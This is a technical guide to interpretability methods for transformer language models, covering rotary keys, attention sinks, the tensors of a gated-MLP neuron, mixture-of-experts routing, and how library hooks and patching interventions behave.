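The two layouts are mathematically equivalent if the columns of W_Q and W_K are reordered to match. Meta's Llama code uses adjacent pairs and Hugging Face's uses half-split pairs, so converting weights from one to the other reorders those columns. With 128 numbers per head, coordinate 1 of a key in Meta's code is coordinate 64 in Hugging Face's. Code that rotates a saved key with the wrong pairing returns a vector of the right length with wrong values, and raises no error.

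Some models leave out the rotation in certain layers. Cohere's Command A rotates queries and keys in its sliding-window layers, where tokens attend only to a limited stretch of recent text, but not in its full-attention layers. There, the pre-rotary and post-rotary keys are identical, so copying either key from position 5 to position 9 gives position 9 the same attention score as position 5. The older TransformerLens class has one position setting for the whole model, so it can't represent this arrangement without modification.

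Gemma 3 rotates queries and keys in every layer, but at different speeds in local and global layers. The local (sliding-window) layers use a base of 10,000, and the global layers use a base of 1,000,000. The 4B model also slows the rotation in global layers by a factor of 8. In a 256-dimensional head of that model, the middle pair of dimensions turns by 0.01 radians per token in a local layer and by 0.000125 in a global one. Anyone who rotates a saved key by hand needs the settings for the layer it came from.

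The older TransformerLens class chooses the correct base when it loads Gemma 3. But in the May 2026 source, when a prompt exceeds the precomputed length, the code mistakenly rebuilds the table of angles with the global base in local layers too. The post-rotary keys in those layers would then be wrong from the second token onwards.

### Scores and patterns

"Attention" can refer to the numbers before or after the softmax, and some models modify the scores in between:

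```
raw score        s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d_head         with post-rotary q and k
capped score     c · tanh(s_ij / c)                 Gemma 2, with c = 50
masked score     −∞ where token i cannot see token j
pattern          A_ij = softmax over j
```

In TransformerLens, `hook_attn_scores` fires after capping and masking, and `hook_pattern` fires after the softmax. The older class has no hook for the raw scores. Subtracting two saved score tensors gives undefined values at masked entries, because both tensors hold minus infinity there.

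Capping strongly affects edits to attention scores. In Gemma 2, raising a token's raw attention score from 100 to 110 raises the capped score only from 48.2 to 48.8. Adding 10 at `hook_attn_scores` instead bypasses the cap and multiplies the token's attention weight relative to every other token by about 22,000.

BLOOM adds position information to the attention scores as a penalty that grows with distance. It does not rotate its keys, so a key copied from position 5 to position 9 gets the penalty for position 9.

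There are also two ways to remove a token from a head's attention. Suppose the pattern over three tokens is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). Setting the first weight to zero at `hook_pattern` gives (0, 0.3, 0.1), so z loses that token's value and the other weights stay the same. Setting the first score to minus infinity gives (0, 0.75, 0.25), because the softmax redistributes the weight. The first edit measures what the token contributed through the head, and the second measures what the head would do if it couldn't attend to the token.

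### Attention sinks

Heads often place a large share of their weight on the first few tokens, called *attention sinks*, even when those tokens have little to do with the text. MIT HAN Lab attributes this to the softmax, which forces the weights to sum to 1 even when a head has nothing useful to attend to. Its StreamingLLM method always keeps the first four tokens while discarding other old ones, which kept generation stable over more than four million tokens.

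OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in 2025, give each head a learned alternative. *Implementing Flash-Attention with Softmax Offset (Sinks)* describes it as a positive number in the softmax's denominator. Writing that number as exp(b), the pattern becomes:

```
A_ij = exp(s_ij) / (exp(b) + Σ_{j' ≤ i} exp(s_ij'))
```

The code that Unsloth quotes appends b to the scores, as if b were another token's score, and then applies the softmax. This extra entry has no value vector, so its share of the weight adds nothing to z. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* describes both these learned sinks and Qwen3-Next's gate on z as attempts to address first-token sinks.

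The weights on visible tokens now sum to less than 1. If exp(b) is 2 and a head sees two tokens with scores of 0, each gets a weight of 1/4, for a total of 0.5. Adding 1.1 to both scores raises the total to 0.75, whereas in an ordinary softmax it would change nothing. Mistakenly rescaling the original pattern to sum to 1 would double z.

The row sum also affects biases. The attention layers of gpt-oss have a value bias, as GPT-2's do, but in gpt-oss the amount it adds to z varies with the share of attention that goes to the sink.

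The sink has no key to patch because b is a parameter of the attention layer, stored as `sinks`. Setting b to minus infinity removes the sink and restores the ordinary softmax, whereas setting b to zero still adds exp(0) = 1 to the denominator.

An implementation can also compute attention without the sink and then rescale the result to account for it. According to Hugging Face, the version of gpt-oss that uses PyTorch's Flex Attention does this. The final z is the same, but code that captures the result before rescaling gets a larger vector. TransformerLens's `maintain_native_attention` option leaves Hugging Face's attention unwrapped for models with sinks, so an experimenter should confirm that `hook_attn_scores` fires before relying on it.

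## MLP outputs and neurons in gated MLPs

Each neuron in GPT-2's MLP has one value before the nonlinearity and one after it, so "pre-activation" and "post-activation" each refer to a single tensor. Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma use a *gated MLP*, which computes four values per neuron. Any of the four could be called "the neuron's activation", and they can differ in sign as well as size.

### From two matrices to three

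GPT-2's MLP multiplies its normalised input x by W_in, applies GELU and multiplies the result by W_out. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) also includes the biases, one added after each matrix multiplication.

A gated MLP has two input matrices and usually no biases:

```
gate       = x W_gate               gate branch
up         = x W_up                 up branch
n          = act(gate) ⊙ up         neuron activations
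MLP output = n W_down
```

The function act is SiLU, also known as Swish, in most of these models. SiLU is g / (1 + e^−g), which is close to zero for very negative g and close to g for large positive g. A gated MLP with SiLU is called SwiGLU. *Prox* (2026) lists Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral among the models that use SwiGLU. Gemma uses GELU instead of SiLU. In Llama 3 8B, x has 4,096 numbers per token, while gate, up and n have 14,336 each.

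Model developers adopted gating because it worked better in practice. *Divine Benevolence is an x²* (2026) offers an explanation based on function approximation. With a ReLU gate, each neuron computes a piecewise quadratic function of its input, whereas an ordinary ReLU neuron computes a piecewise linear one.

Steering strengths at the MLP's input don't transfer between gated and two-matrix MLPs, even if the vectors have comparable lengths. If a gated neuron has a gate of 2 and an up value of −0.5, doubling the MLP's input x doubles both, and the neuron's activation goes from −0.88 to −3.93, a factor of about 4.5. A GELU neuron in a two-matrix MLP with a pre-activation of 2 and no bias would grow by a factor of only 2.05.

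### Four candidates for one neuron

The same neuron shows how far the definitions can diverge:

| Tensor | Equation | Value | Where a hook finds it in Hugging Face's Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| gate before the nonlinearity | x W_gate | 2 | output of `gate_proj` |
| gate after the nonlinearity | SiLU(x W_gate) | 1.76 | output of `act_fn` |
| up branch | x W_up | −0.5 | output of `up_proj` |
| product | SiLU(x W_gate) ⊙ x W_up | −0.88 | input to `down_proj` |

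Someone who records the gate would report a strong positive activation, while someone who records the product would report a negative activation for the same neuron. A disagreement this large can't arise in GPT-2, because GELU never returns less than −0.17, so a strongly active neuron is always positive.

Published notation is also inconsistent. *Prox* writes h for the gate after the nonlinearity and s for the product. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) writes q for the gate after the nonlinearity and h for the product. Both papers use u for the up branch, so a reader who matches symbols between them will identify u correctly but confuse the two meanings of h.

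### Why the product is the neuron activation

As in GPT-2, the MLP output is a sum with one term per neuron. With w_i for row i of W_down:

```
MLP output = Σ_i n_i w_i = Σ_i SiLU(gate_i) up_i w_i
```

Neuron i adds the vector SiLU(gate_i) up_i w_i to the module output. Of the four values, only the product SiLU(gate_i) up_i gives this vector when multiplied by w_i. In the example, the neuron adds −0.88 w_i. Multiplying the activated gate by w_i instead gives 1.76 w_i, which is twice as long and points the opposite way.

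The product also corresponds to the post-activation in GPT-2, since both are inputs to the last projection. Ferrando and colleagues describe how to attribute a logit to whole components. An analysis that does this for neurons, by multiplying their activations by their output weights, also works in Llama if it uses the product as the activation. In Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, the analysis must also apply the rescaling from the normalisation after the MLP to each neuron's term.

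The other three tensors are still valid intervention locations. Experiments should read a neuron's gate to test whether it opens and the up branch to test what passes through it, but neither tensor alone measures how much the neuron contributes.

### How the choice changes an intervention

The next table shows the product that results from editing one tensor in the example neuron and letting the model recompute everything after it.

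| Edited tensor | Set to 0 | Doubled | Increased by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gate before the nonlinearity | 0 | −1.96 | −1.43 |
| gate after the nonlinearity | 0 | −1.76 | −1.38 |
| up branch | 0 | −1.76 | 0.88 |
| product | 0 | −1.76 | 0.12 |

Setting any of the four tensors to zero removes the neuron's contribution, because SiLU(0) is 0, so a zero ablation can't show which one a hook modifies. Adding a constant does show this, and in this example it changes the sign of the result at two of the locations.

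Copying from another run is where the choice matters most. Suppose the current run is the example above and the other run has a gate of −5 and an up value of 3:

| | Current run | Other run |
|---|---|---|
| gate after the nonlinearity | 1.76 | −0.03 |
| up branch | −0.5 | 3 |
| product | −0.88 | −0.10 |

Copying the product gives −0.10, as it should, and copying the activated gate alone gives 0.02. Copying the up branch alone gives 5.28, far outside the neuron's output in either run, because the current run's open gate lets through a value that the other run's gate had blocked. This patch makes the neuron look very important, although it was almost inactive in the run that supplied the value.

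The two partial patches also don't add up to the full one. They change the product by 0.90 and 6.17, a total of 7.06, while copying both branches changes it by 0.78. The difference is an interaction term:

```
change from both = change from gate + change from up + Δact(gate) · Δup
0.78             = 0.90             + 6.17           − 6.28
```

A circuit search that gives the gate and up branches separate edges should find interactions between them. If the question is only which neurons matter, treating the product of the two branches as one node is simpler.

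Mean ablation, which replaces a tensor with its average, raises the same problem. Mean ablation of a neuron requires the average of the product of its activated gate and up value. Over these two runs, that average is −0.49, but multiplying the average activated gate by the average up value gives 1.08.

### What libraries call them

In TransformerLens, `hook_pre` is the gate before the nonlinearity, `hook_pre_linear` is the up branch and `hook_post` is the product. The gate after the nonlinearity has no hook of its own, but applying the activation function to a saved `hook_pre` recovers it.

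In TransformerLens, `hook_pre` is the input to the nonlinearity, so it maps to `in.hook_out` for a plain MLP and to `gate.hook_out` for a gated one. `W_in` is the matrix that produces this input in GPT-2, but in Llama it is the up matrix, whose output bypasses the nonlinearity. A script that multiplies the MLP's input by `W_in` to reproduce `hook_pre` therefore works on GPT-2 but returns `hook_pre_linear` on Llama. The library's guide to TransformerBridge describes `hook_pre` as coming through `mlp.in.hook_out`, which is true only for the plain MLP.

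pyvene, a library from Stanford's natural language processing group, is built around interventions. Its pyvene reference describes each model file as a mapping from abstract location names to Hugging Face modules. The Llama file has mapped `mlp_activation` to the output of `act_fn`, the gate after the nonlinearity. The GPT-2 file uses the same rule, the output of the activation function, and there it does give the neuron activation. For the example neuron in Llama, `mlp_activation` would return 1.76 and TransformerLens' `hook_post` would return −0.88. Since a mapping can change between versions, it is worth printing the entry for `mlp_activation` in `llama_type_to_module_mapping` before using the name.

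The ambiguity is easy to avoid, because pyvene also accepts a direct path to a module, ending in `.input` or `.output`. For layer 10 of a Llama language model, the product is:

```
model.layers[10].mlp.down_proj.input
```

In plain PyTorch, a forward pre-hook on `down_proj` reaches the same tensor and can replace it.

### Inner hooks that may not fire

According to the documentation for TransformerLens' newer class, a gated MLP's inner hooks fire only in compatibility mode, which imitates the older class, and only when processed weights are enabled. Otherwise, the library calls Hugging Face's MLP as a single unit, and only the hooks on the MLP's input and output fire.

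An ablation attached to `hook_post` outside that mode would then leave the logits unchanged, making the neuron appear unimportant. Before interpreting a null result, an experimenter should confirm that the hook ran, for instance by having it increment a counter.

Processing the weights does not by itself change the four neuron tensors. A common step folds the normalisation's learned scale g into the matrices that follow. With û for the vector before that scale:

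```
(û ⊙ g) W_gate = û (diag(g) W_gate)
```

Processing leaves the gate and up-branch values unchanged, apart from rounding. It changes the MLP's input from û ⊙ g to û, so a vector saved at that location before processing would be wrong afterward.

### Fused gate and up projections

Some models store W_gate and W_up as one matrix. Microsoft's Phi-3 has a module called `gate_up_proj`, whose output contains all the gate values followed by all the up values. Phi-3-mini has 8,192 neurons per layer, so this output has 16,384 numbers per token:

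```
gate_i = fused[i]
up_i   = fused[8192 + i]
```

Index 9,000 is therefore the up value of neuron 808, and there is no neuron 9,000. Setting either index 808 or index 9,000 to zero removes neuron 808, so an ablation script that loops over all 16,384 positions would count every neuron twice.

TransformerLens handles such models with `JointGateUpMLPBridge`. This class splits the fused matrix into two linear layers and recomputes the MLP's forward pass from them, so `hook_pre`, `hook_pre_linear` and `hook_post` have the same meanings as in Llama. According to the documentation, the class exists to give access to the separate branches. The documentation does not repeat the restriction to compatibility mode, so the inner hooks might fire on Phi-3 outside that mode, where they do not fire on Llama. candle-mi, an interpretability library written in Rust, also treats separate gated, fused gated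 and plain MLPs as three different layouts.

The software that runs the model can also introduce fusion. vLLM, a library for fast inference, provides activation operations that take a fused tensor, apply the nonlinearity to the first half and multiply the result by the second half. A hook on the operation's output gets the product, and a hook on its input gets both branches before the nonlinearity. The activated gate exists only inside the operation. Code that hooks "the activation function's output" would return the product in vLLM and the activated gate in Hugging Face's Llama.

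Gemma 3n adds a fifth candidate. According to vLLM's documentation, it makes the gate values sparse before applying GELU:

```
gate    = x W_gate
sparse  = topk(gate)
product = GELU(sparse) ⊙ up
```

Hugging Face's implementation computes a cutoff from the mean and spread of a token's gate values, subtracts it from each value and sets negative results to zero. Editing one neuron's gate value before this step can therefore shift the cutoff for every other neuron in the layer, while editing the product affects only the chosen neuron.

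In any layout, an experimenter can check which half of a fused tensor is the gate by applying the activation function to one half, multiplying the result by the other half and comparing the product with the input to the last projection. Swapping the halves changes the product. For example, SiLU(2) × (−0.5) is −0.88, but SiLU(−0.5) × 2 is −0.38.

### Evidence from gated neurons

*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) treats the product as the neuron's activation. It studies 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families, and its main analysis doesn't require running them on any text. Each neuron has three weight vectors: its columns of W_gate and W_up, which determine what it reads, and its row of W_down, which determines what it writes. Gerstner and Schütze compared the directions of these vectors,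 counting a cosine similarity above 0.5 or below −0.5 as clear alignment.

In Llama-3.2-3B, 25% of neurons write in a direction close to one they read, and the share reaches 50% in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of these neurons belong to one class, which the paper calls conditional enrichment. Their output row aligns with the up vector but not with the gate vector. The up branch measures how much of a direction is already in the residual stream, and the gate controls whether the neuron adds more of it. Patching the gate therefore tests that condition, while patching the up branch tests the amount.

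The gate and up vectors are mostly close to perpendicular, so the gate's weights alone don't show what sign the up branch will have. This makes the gate a poor stand-in for the product. Perpendicular vectors can still respond to the same concept, though. The paper's example is (1, 0) and (0, 1), which both have a cosine of about 0.7 with (1, 1). A neuron with these two reading vectors is strongly positive mainly when both coordinates are positive, a stricter condition than either vector would impose alone. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking. When both coordinates are negative, the product is also positive but usually small.

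The results also differ from earlier work on GPT-2, which found neurons that write against the direction they read mostly in early layers. In the gated models, these neurons appear mostly in late layers. The models differ in more than their MLPs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of gating, but it is a reason to be careful about applying neuron-level findings from one design to the other.

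In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) then ran OLMo-7B-0424 on slightly more than 20 million tokens from its training data and recorded summary statistics of all four tensors for every neuron. For each neuron, they sorted the tokens into four groups by the signs of the gate and up branches, and kept the 16 most extreme examples of each tensor in each group. They use TransformerLens' names for three of the tensors, call the gate after the nonlinearity "swish", and use "final activation" only for the product.

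A single number would not fully describe neuron 9634 in layer 31, the last layer. Its output row points towards the word "again", and its gate and up vectors both point away from it. On 67.7% of tokens, the gate value was positive and the up value was negative, which makes their product negative. The weights alone did not predict this sign, because the gate and up vectors are so similar that their values should usually have the same sign.

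The clearest examples came from the 17.34% of tokens where both branches were negative, making their product positive. The largest of these products often occurred where "again" was a plausible next word, such as after "once". They reached at most 1.58, compared with extremes of 3.48 and −5.12 when the gate was positive, so a list of the neuron's strongest activations would have left them out.

Recording only the gate would have hidden them even more. SiLU never falls below about −0.28, so a product of 1.58 with a negative gate requires an up value of −5.7 or lower. Someone looking only at the activated gate would probably conclude from its near-zero value that the neuron was off. ReLU is exactly zero for negative inputs, so treating SiLU as a smooth version of it would lead to the same mistake.

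This example covers only one neuron, chosen because its output weights were easy to interpret, and the text examples are correlational. Gerstner and Schütze left ablation experiments for later work. The example still shows that the negative part of SiLU can contribute to the residual stream in a way that matches the context.

### The sign of a neuron is partly a convention

The two papers describe neuron 9634 with opposite signs. In the 2025 paper, the neuron's output row points away from "again", and the neuron is often positive before words such as "meanwhile" and "instead". In *GLUScope*, the output row points towards "again", and the neuron is negative before those words.

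Both descriptions can be correct, because a gated MLP has a symmetry that the 2025 paper points out. Reversing a neuron's up vector and its output row leaves the model's behaviour unchanged:

```
SiLU(gate_i) · (−up_i) · (−w_i) = SiLU(gate_i) · up_i · w_i
```

The product changes sign, but what the neuron adds to the residual stream does not. A statement such as "neuron 9634 fires negatively on this token" therefore has a definite meaning only if the direction of the output row is also specified. The sign reversal is probably due to the weight preprocessing that Gerstner and Schütze use in *GLUScope*.

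The size of the product is also partly arbitrary. Multiplying the up vector by 10 and dividing the output row by 10 makes the product ten times larger without changing the contribution. For comparing neurons, a better measure is |n_i| times the length of w_i, which is the length of the vector that neuron i adds to the module output. Neither the gate nor the pre-activation of a GELU neuron in GPT-2 can be rescaled this way, because SiLU and GELU are not linear.

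Within one fixed set of weights, the signs can still carry information. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) also takes the product as the neuron activation and looks for patterns in its signs across 175 concepts. Because SiLU keeps the sign of its input, the sign of each activation is the sign of the gate times the sign of the up value. This multiplication could have destroyed any readable pattern, as the paper notes, but between 165 and 175 concepts, depending on the model, exceeded the level expected by chance. The scores for individual dimensions were within 0.05 of those for the residual stream. The paper presents these results as correlations and doesn't claim that the neurons write the concepts into the stream. Reversing a neuron's sign convention would reverse its entry in every pattern, so a saved sign pattern is valid only for the weights it came from.

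## MLP locations in mixture-of-experts layers

Every MLP described so far applies the same weights to every token. A *mixture-of-experts* (MoE) layer instead contains many MLPs, called *experts*, and a small *router* picks a few of them for each token. This lets the model have far more parameters than it uses on any one token. According to Hugging Face's *Llama4*, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick uses 17 billion of its roughly 400 billion. To identify a neuron in an MoE layer, an experimenter needs to name the expert as well as the layer and neuron number, as in "neuron 300 of expert 5 in layer 10".

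### How a layer routes a token

Mixtral 8x7B, which Mistral AI released in December 2023, has eight experts per layer and uses two for each token. With x for the normalised input, W_r for the router's matrix and k for the number of experts used, the layer computes:

```
r       = x W_r                                  router logits, one per expert
S       = the k experts with the largest r_e     chosen experts
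w_e     = exp(r_e) / Σ_{e' in S} exp(r_e')       routing weights, for e in S
output  = Σ_{e in S} w_e f_e(x)                  weighted sum
```

Here f_e is expert e, a gated MLP with its own W_gate, W_up and W_down. The softmax covers only the chosen experts, so the two weights sum to 1. Taking a softmax over all eight experts and then dividing the two chosen values by their sum gives the same weights.

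Some models skip the division that makes the selected experts' weights sum to 1. Athmaram, Rao and Ma report in *What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) that the weights in OLMoE, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, sum to about 0.4. DeepSeek-V3 adds a bias to each expert's score when choosing experts but leaves it out of the weights, so the experts with the highest unbiased scores don't always run.

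Many models also have *shared experts*, which process every token regardless of which experts the router selects. *MASCing* (2026) contrasts Mixtral, where the router selects among all experts, with DeepSeekMoE and Qwen1.5-MoE, which combine routed and shared experts. The layer adds the shared expert's output to the weighted sum of the routed experts' outputs. Qwen1.5-MoE first multiplies the shared expert's output by a gate between 0 and 1, so the output of the shared expert module differs from what it adds to the layer's output.

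In all these models, a token's routing depends only on its own x. *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2025) also describes *expert-choice* routing, in which each expert takes a fixed number of tokens from the sequence. Patching one token can then change which experts process another token in the same layer.

### The candidate tensors

Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, released in 2025, has 128 experts in each of its 48 layers and routes each token to eight of them. Like Mixtral, it has no shared expert.

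| Location | Definition | Numbers per token, Mixtral | Numbers per token, Qwen3-30B-A3B | Tokens it exists for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| layer input | x | 4,096 | 2,048 | all |
| router logits | r | 8 | 128 | all |
| routing weights | w_e for e in S | 2 | 8 | all |
| one expert's hidden activations | act(x W_gate) ⊙ x W_up, with that expert's matrices | 14,336 | 768 | those routed to the expert |
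| expert output before weighting | f_e(x) | 4,096 | 2,048 | those routed to the expert |
| expert output after weighting | w_e f_e(x) | 4,096 | 2,048 | those routed to the expert |
| shared expert's output | same form as f_e(x) | none | none | all, in models that have one |
| total output | weighted sum, plus any shared expert | 4,096 | 2,048 | all |

Only the total output corresponds to a dense model's MLP output. In Mixtral and Qwen3, it is also the layer's MLP contribution to the residual stream. Each neuron's contribution is multiplied by its expert's routing weight. For example, a neuron with an activation of 2 in an expert with a routing weight of 0.3 adds 0.6 times its output row.

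The tensors inside an expert have one row for each token routed to it, so their shape changes with the prompt. Each layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B routes every token to 8 of its 128 experts, so a ten-token prompt produces 80 token-expert pairs and leaves at least 48 experts unused. Row 3 of an expert's tensor, counting from zero, belongs to the fourth token routed to that expert, which is rarely the fourth token of the prompt. Matching saved expert activations to their tokens therefore requires the token indices.

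Routing complicates patching between prompts. If token 7 went through expert 5 in one run but not in the other, the second run has no expert 5 output to copy for that token. An experimenter can compute one by applying expert 5 to the token's x, but the model never used that vector. For mean ablation at tokens that used an expert, the right replacement is the expert's average output over only the tokens it processed. If the expert processes 10% of tokens, that average is ten times its average over all tokens with absences counted as zero.

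### Three ways to remove an expert

Suppose a Mixtral-like layer gives expert A a weight of 0.7 and expert B a weight of 0.3. Expert C ranks third, and the exponentials of the router logits for A, B and C are in the ratio 7 : 3 : 1.75. Suppose also that the residual stream has two dimensions, and that the experts' outputs are (10, 0) for A, (0, 10) for B and (0, −10) for C.

| Intervention | Routing weights | Layer output | Change |
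|---|---|---|---|
| none | A 0.7, B 0.3 | (7, 3) | |
| set B's output to zero | A 0.7, B 0.3 | (7, 0) | (0, −3) |
| mask B after selection, renormalise | A 1 | (10, 0) | (3, −3) |
| mask B before selection | A 0.8, C 0.2 | (8, −2) | (1, −5) |

Zeroing B's output, or setting B's weight to zero without rescaling A's, removes exactly what B contributed. Either method is right for attributing an effect to B.

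Renormalising also makes A's contribution 43% larger, so a change in the prediction might come from A. In Mixtral, it leaves the layer with only one active expert, which never happens when the model runs normally.

Masking B before selection means setting its logit to minus infinity, so the router selects C instead. This tests how the model would behave if B did not exist, so the result includes C's contribution. C is not necessarily worse than B. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the chosen routes in four models, including Qwen3-30B-A3B, with alternatives that used the same compute. On the uncertain tokens that matter for hard reasoning, some routes the router did not select had lower loss. If masking B improves a prediction, B was not necessarily harmful, because C may have been better.

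The three results differ less when the removed expert has a small weight. In a layer with eight active experts, removing one with a weight of 0.05 and renormalising increases the other weights by only about 5%. In OLMoE, masking a logit also rescales the other weights, because the model applies softmax over all 64 experts before selecting the active ones.

### Upstream patches can change the routing

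The router logits depend on x, so steering or patching an earlier location can send a token to different experts and abruptly change the layer's output. Suppose an upstream edit lowers B's logit until it almost equals C's, while the experts' outputs stay the same. The weights are then 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, and the layer outputs (8, 2). A slightly stronger edit replaces B with C at the same weight, and the output jumps to (8, −2). A strength sweep can therefore show a sudden jump unrelated to the steered concept. Gradient-based estimates don't capture the jump because they treat the set of chosen experts as fixed.

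*Freezing the routing* removes this path. The experimenter records the chosen experts and their weights in an unedited run and imposes them on the edited run. In the example, the layer then outputs (7, 3) on both sides of the switch. In a real layer, the experts' outputs also change because they receive the new x, and a frozen run includes that change. The difference between the edited runs with free and frozen routing shows how much of the edit's effect depends on rerouting. Freezing only the set of experts, while the model recomputes their weights, is a separate intervention and gives (8, 2) just past the switch.

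Whether to freeze the routing depends on the question. With free routing, copying resid_pre from another prompt at every token reproduces the other run, including its choice of experts. With frozen routing, the original prompt's experts process the other prompt's residual stream, a combination that occurs in neither run. Freezing also requires a matching token in the unedited run, which may not exist once steering changes the generated text.

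*RARE* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) found that steering methods from dense models worked poorly on Mixtral, but recovered much of their effect when the model kept the routing from the clean run. The paper's method edits the steering vector δ so that δ W_r = 0, where W_r is the router's weight matrix, which leaves that layer's router logits unchanged. This condition rules out at most 8 of 4,096 dimensions in Mixtral and at most 128 of 2,048 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. It applies to a vector added at the router's input, after normalisation.

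Later routers still drift, because the edit passes through nonlinear layers on its way to them. At selected layers, Zhang and colleagues therefore correct the router's input with values from a clean run:

```
corrected x = clean x + P (edited x − clean x)
```

P removes the part of a vector that would change the output of the router's matrix. Across six models, the full method raised average accuracy on TruthfulQA from 41.0% to 58.6% and the success rate of factual edits from 16.8% to 96.3%. Those gains also depend on how the steering vector was built, so the Mixtral comparison is more direct evidence about routing.

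### Steering through the router

Athmaram and colleagues steered Qwen3-30B-A3B through its router alone. For each topic or format, they ran a few typical tokens through the model and noted which expert most often ranked first at each layer. During generation, they added a constant, usually 8, to that expert's router logit. The router still picked the other seven experts.

One test used prompts ending in the colon of a Python type annotation. In layers 8 to 39, the experimenters steered the model towards the experts it uses for the colon in clock times. Digits rose from 8.7% to 79.2% of the output, compared with 1.8% when they steered towards random experts. Steering only the first four generated tokens still produced 60% digits, probably because digits already in the text make more digits likely.

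Topics were harder to steer. A set of religion experts, identified from Chinese words, raised the probability of English religion words to 0.83%, about seven times its level with random experts, but the model's text hardly changed.

Adding 8 to a logit multiplies its exponential by about 2,980, so the edit changes the expert's weight as well as whether it is selected. An expert that ranks first without the bias has a weight of about 0.42, compared with about 0.96 with the bias. With a bias of 6, the target expert already ranked first in every steered layer, but raising the bias to 8 still increased the probability of clock-time tokens from 13.9% to 45.7%.

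Athmaram and colleagues varied the weight directly by forcing the religion expert into the chosen set at several fixed weights. At 0.42, religion words were 3.45 times as likely as in the unmodified model, and at 0.125 the effect disappeared. A random expert did not raise the probability of religion words at any weight. These weights are the values before renormalisation, after which the model applied about 0.55 and 0.27. Papers that report a routing weight therefore need to specify whether it is the value before or after renormalisation.

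OLMoE does not renormalise its routing weights, which changed the outcome of the same experiment. The bias raised the total routing weight from about 0.4 to 0.98, but the share of digits stayed at 4%. Rescaling the steered weights to their original total raised the share to 28%, though only 4 of 40 outputs began with a valid time.

Athmaram and colleagues say that an advantage of router edits is that each expert receives the same input as before. This is exactly true only at the first steered layer, because the edit has already changed the residual stream that later layers receive. A random-expert control has the same problem, so comparing the two is fairer than relying on either result alone.

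Their removal test was inconclusive. Over 64 prompts, removing one religion expert at one layer lowered the probability of religion words by 0.26 percentage points more than removing a matched control did, with a 95% interval from 0.62 points more to 0.04 points less. They suggest that the model may compensate for a missing expert. Their description of the operation fits any of the three removals above, including the one that lets another expert take the removed expert's place, which is itself a form of compensation.

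*Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) also biases router logits in the middle layers, but scales each bias by the expert's association with a language and by the expert's original logit. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) instead shifts a token's routing position towards a target expert's centroid. This raised the probability of time-related words from 0.17 to 0.49, but the same edit for discourse words raised their probability by only 7%.

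### Llama 4 applies the weight before the expert

Llama 4 has a shared expert and, by Hugging Face's default settings, sends each token to one of 16 routed experts. A softmax over one expert would always give 1, so the model uses a sigmoid of the logit as the weight. It then multiplies the expert's input by this weight:

```
Mixtral    w_e f_e(x)
Llama 4    f_e(w_e x)        w_e = sigmoid(r_e)
```

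Applying the weight to the output of f_e gives a different result from applying it to the input because f_e is nonlinear. The neuron from the previous section has a gate of 2, an up value of −0.5 and a product of −0.88. Applying a weight of 0.5 to the output changes −0.88 to −0.44. Applying it to the input halves both the gate and the up value, so the product becomes SiLU(1) × (−0.25) = −0.18.

In Llama 4, no tensor holds the expert's output before weighting. A script that multiplies the expert's output by the routing weight, as Mixtral requires, applies the weight twice. Setting the weight to zero still removes the expert, because these experts have no biases and so map zero to zero.

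Hugging Face's code confirms that the weighting happens before the experts run. It copies the token vectors for every expert, multiplies each copy by that expert's routing weights, which are zero for tokens routed elsewhere, and passes the results to the experts. In this implementation, every expert has a row for every token, but most rows are all zeros.

Huang (2025) fixed a bug in this step. An earlier change had dropped a transpose, so the weights multiplied the wrong rows and Llama 4 produced garbage. A user confirmed the bug in versions 4.54, 4.55 and 4.56 of the library and found correct output in 4.53. Any Llama 4 intervention run on the three faulty versions needs repeating.

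### When all experts share one tensor

VeOmni's *Qwen3 MoE training guide* describes how older versions of Hugging Face's library implemented most MoE models. Each expert was a separate module, and the layer looped over them. A hook on `experts[5].down_proj` could read expert 5's hidden activations from that projection's input and the expert's unweighted result from its output.

Version 5 removed those modules. According to Hugging Face's *Dynamic weight loading*, the library now merges the matrices of Mixtral's eight experts as it loads them:

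```
block_sparse_moe.experts.0 … 7.w1, w3    →  mlp.experts.gate_up_proj
block_sparse_moe.experts.0 … 7.w2        →  mlp.experts.down_proj
```

Qwen3's MoE models, OLMoE and DeepSeek-V3 go through a similar conversion. Both results of the conversion are parameters, and PyTorch hooks attach only to modules, so individual experts no longer have hook points. An old script that looks up an expert's module path fails with an error rather than silently, because that path no longer exists.

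Sources differ on the order of the axes in `gate_up_proj`, so anyone slicing out an expert needs to print the tensor's shape first. The guide gives the shape as (8, 4096, 28672). VeOmni's *Transformers v5 MoE Weight Loading* lists each expert's stored matrix with hidden units first, which for Mixtral would give (8, 28672, 4096) after stacking and joining. A code comment in vLLM gives the same order as VeOmni, and that order also fits the guide's own instruction to join the matrices along dimension 1.

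Hugging Face's *Experts backends* lists several ways to run the experts. The "eager" version loops over the selected experts, while faster versions batch or fuse the work. On a GPU, a model set to `grouped_mm` switches to `batched_mm` when it starts generating. Code that captures a variable inside one of these functions could therefore work on the prompt but miss every generated token. Calling `model.set_experts_implementation("eager")` keeps the model on the same code path for both.

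For many experiments the boundary of the combined `experts` module is enough. In version 5's Mixtral code, its arguments are the token vectors, the indices of the chosen experts and their weights. One pre-hook can carry out all three removals, whichever backend is active:

```python
layer, expert = model.model.layers[10].mlp, 5

def remove(module, args):
    x, index, weights = args
    if mode == "replace":                      # another expert enters
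        logits = x @ layer.gate.weight.T
        logits[:, expert] = float("-inf")
        top, index = logits.topk(2, dim=-1)
        weights = top.float().softmax(dim=-1).to(weights.dtype)
    else:                                      # same as zeroing its output
        weights = weights.masked_fill(index == expert, 0)
        if mode == "renormalise":
            weights = weights / weights.sum(dim=-1, keepdim=True)
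    return x, index, weights

handle = layer.experts.register_forward_pre_hook(remove)
```

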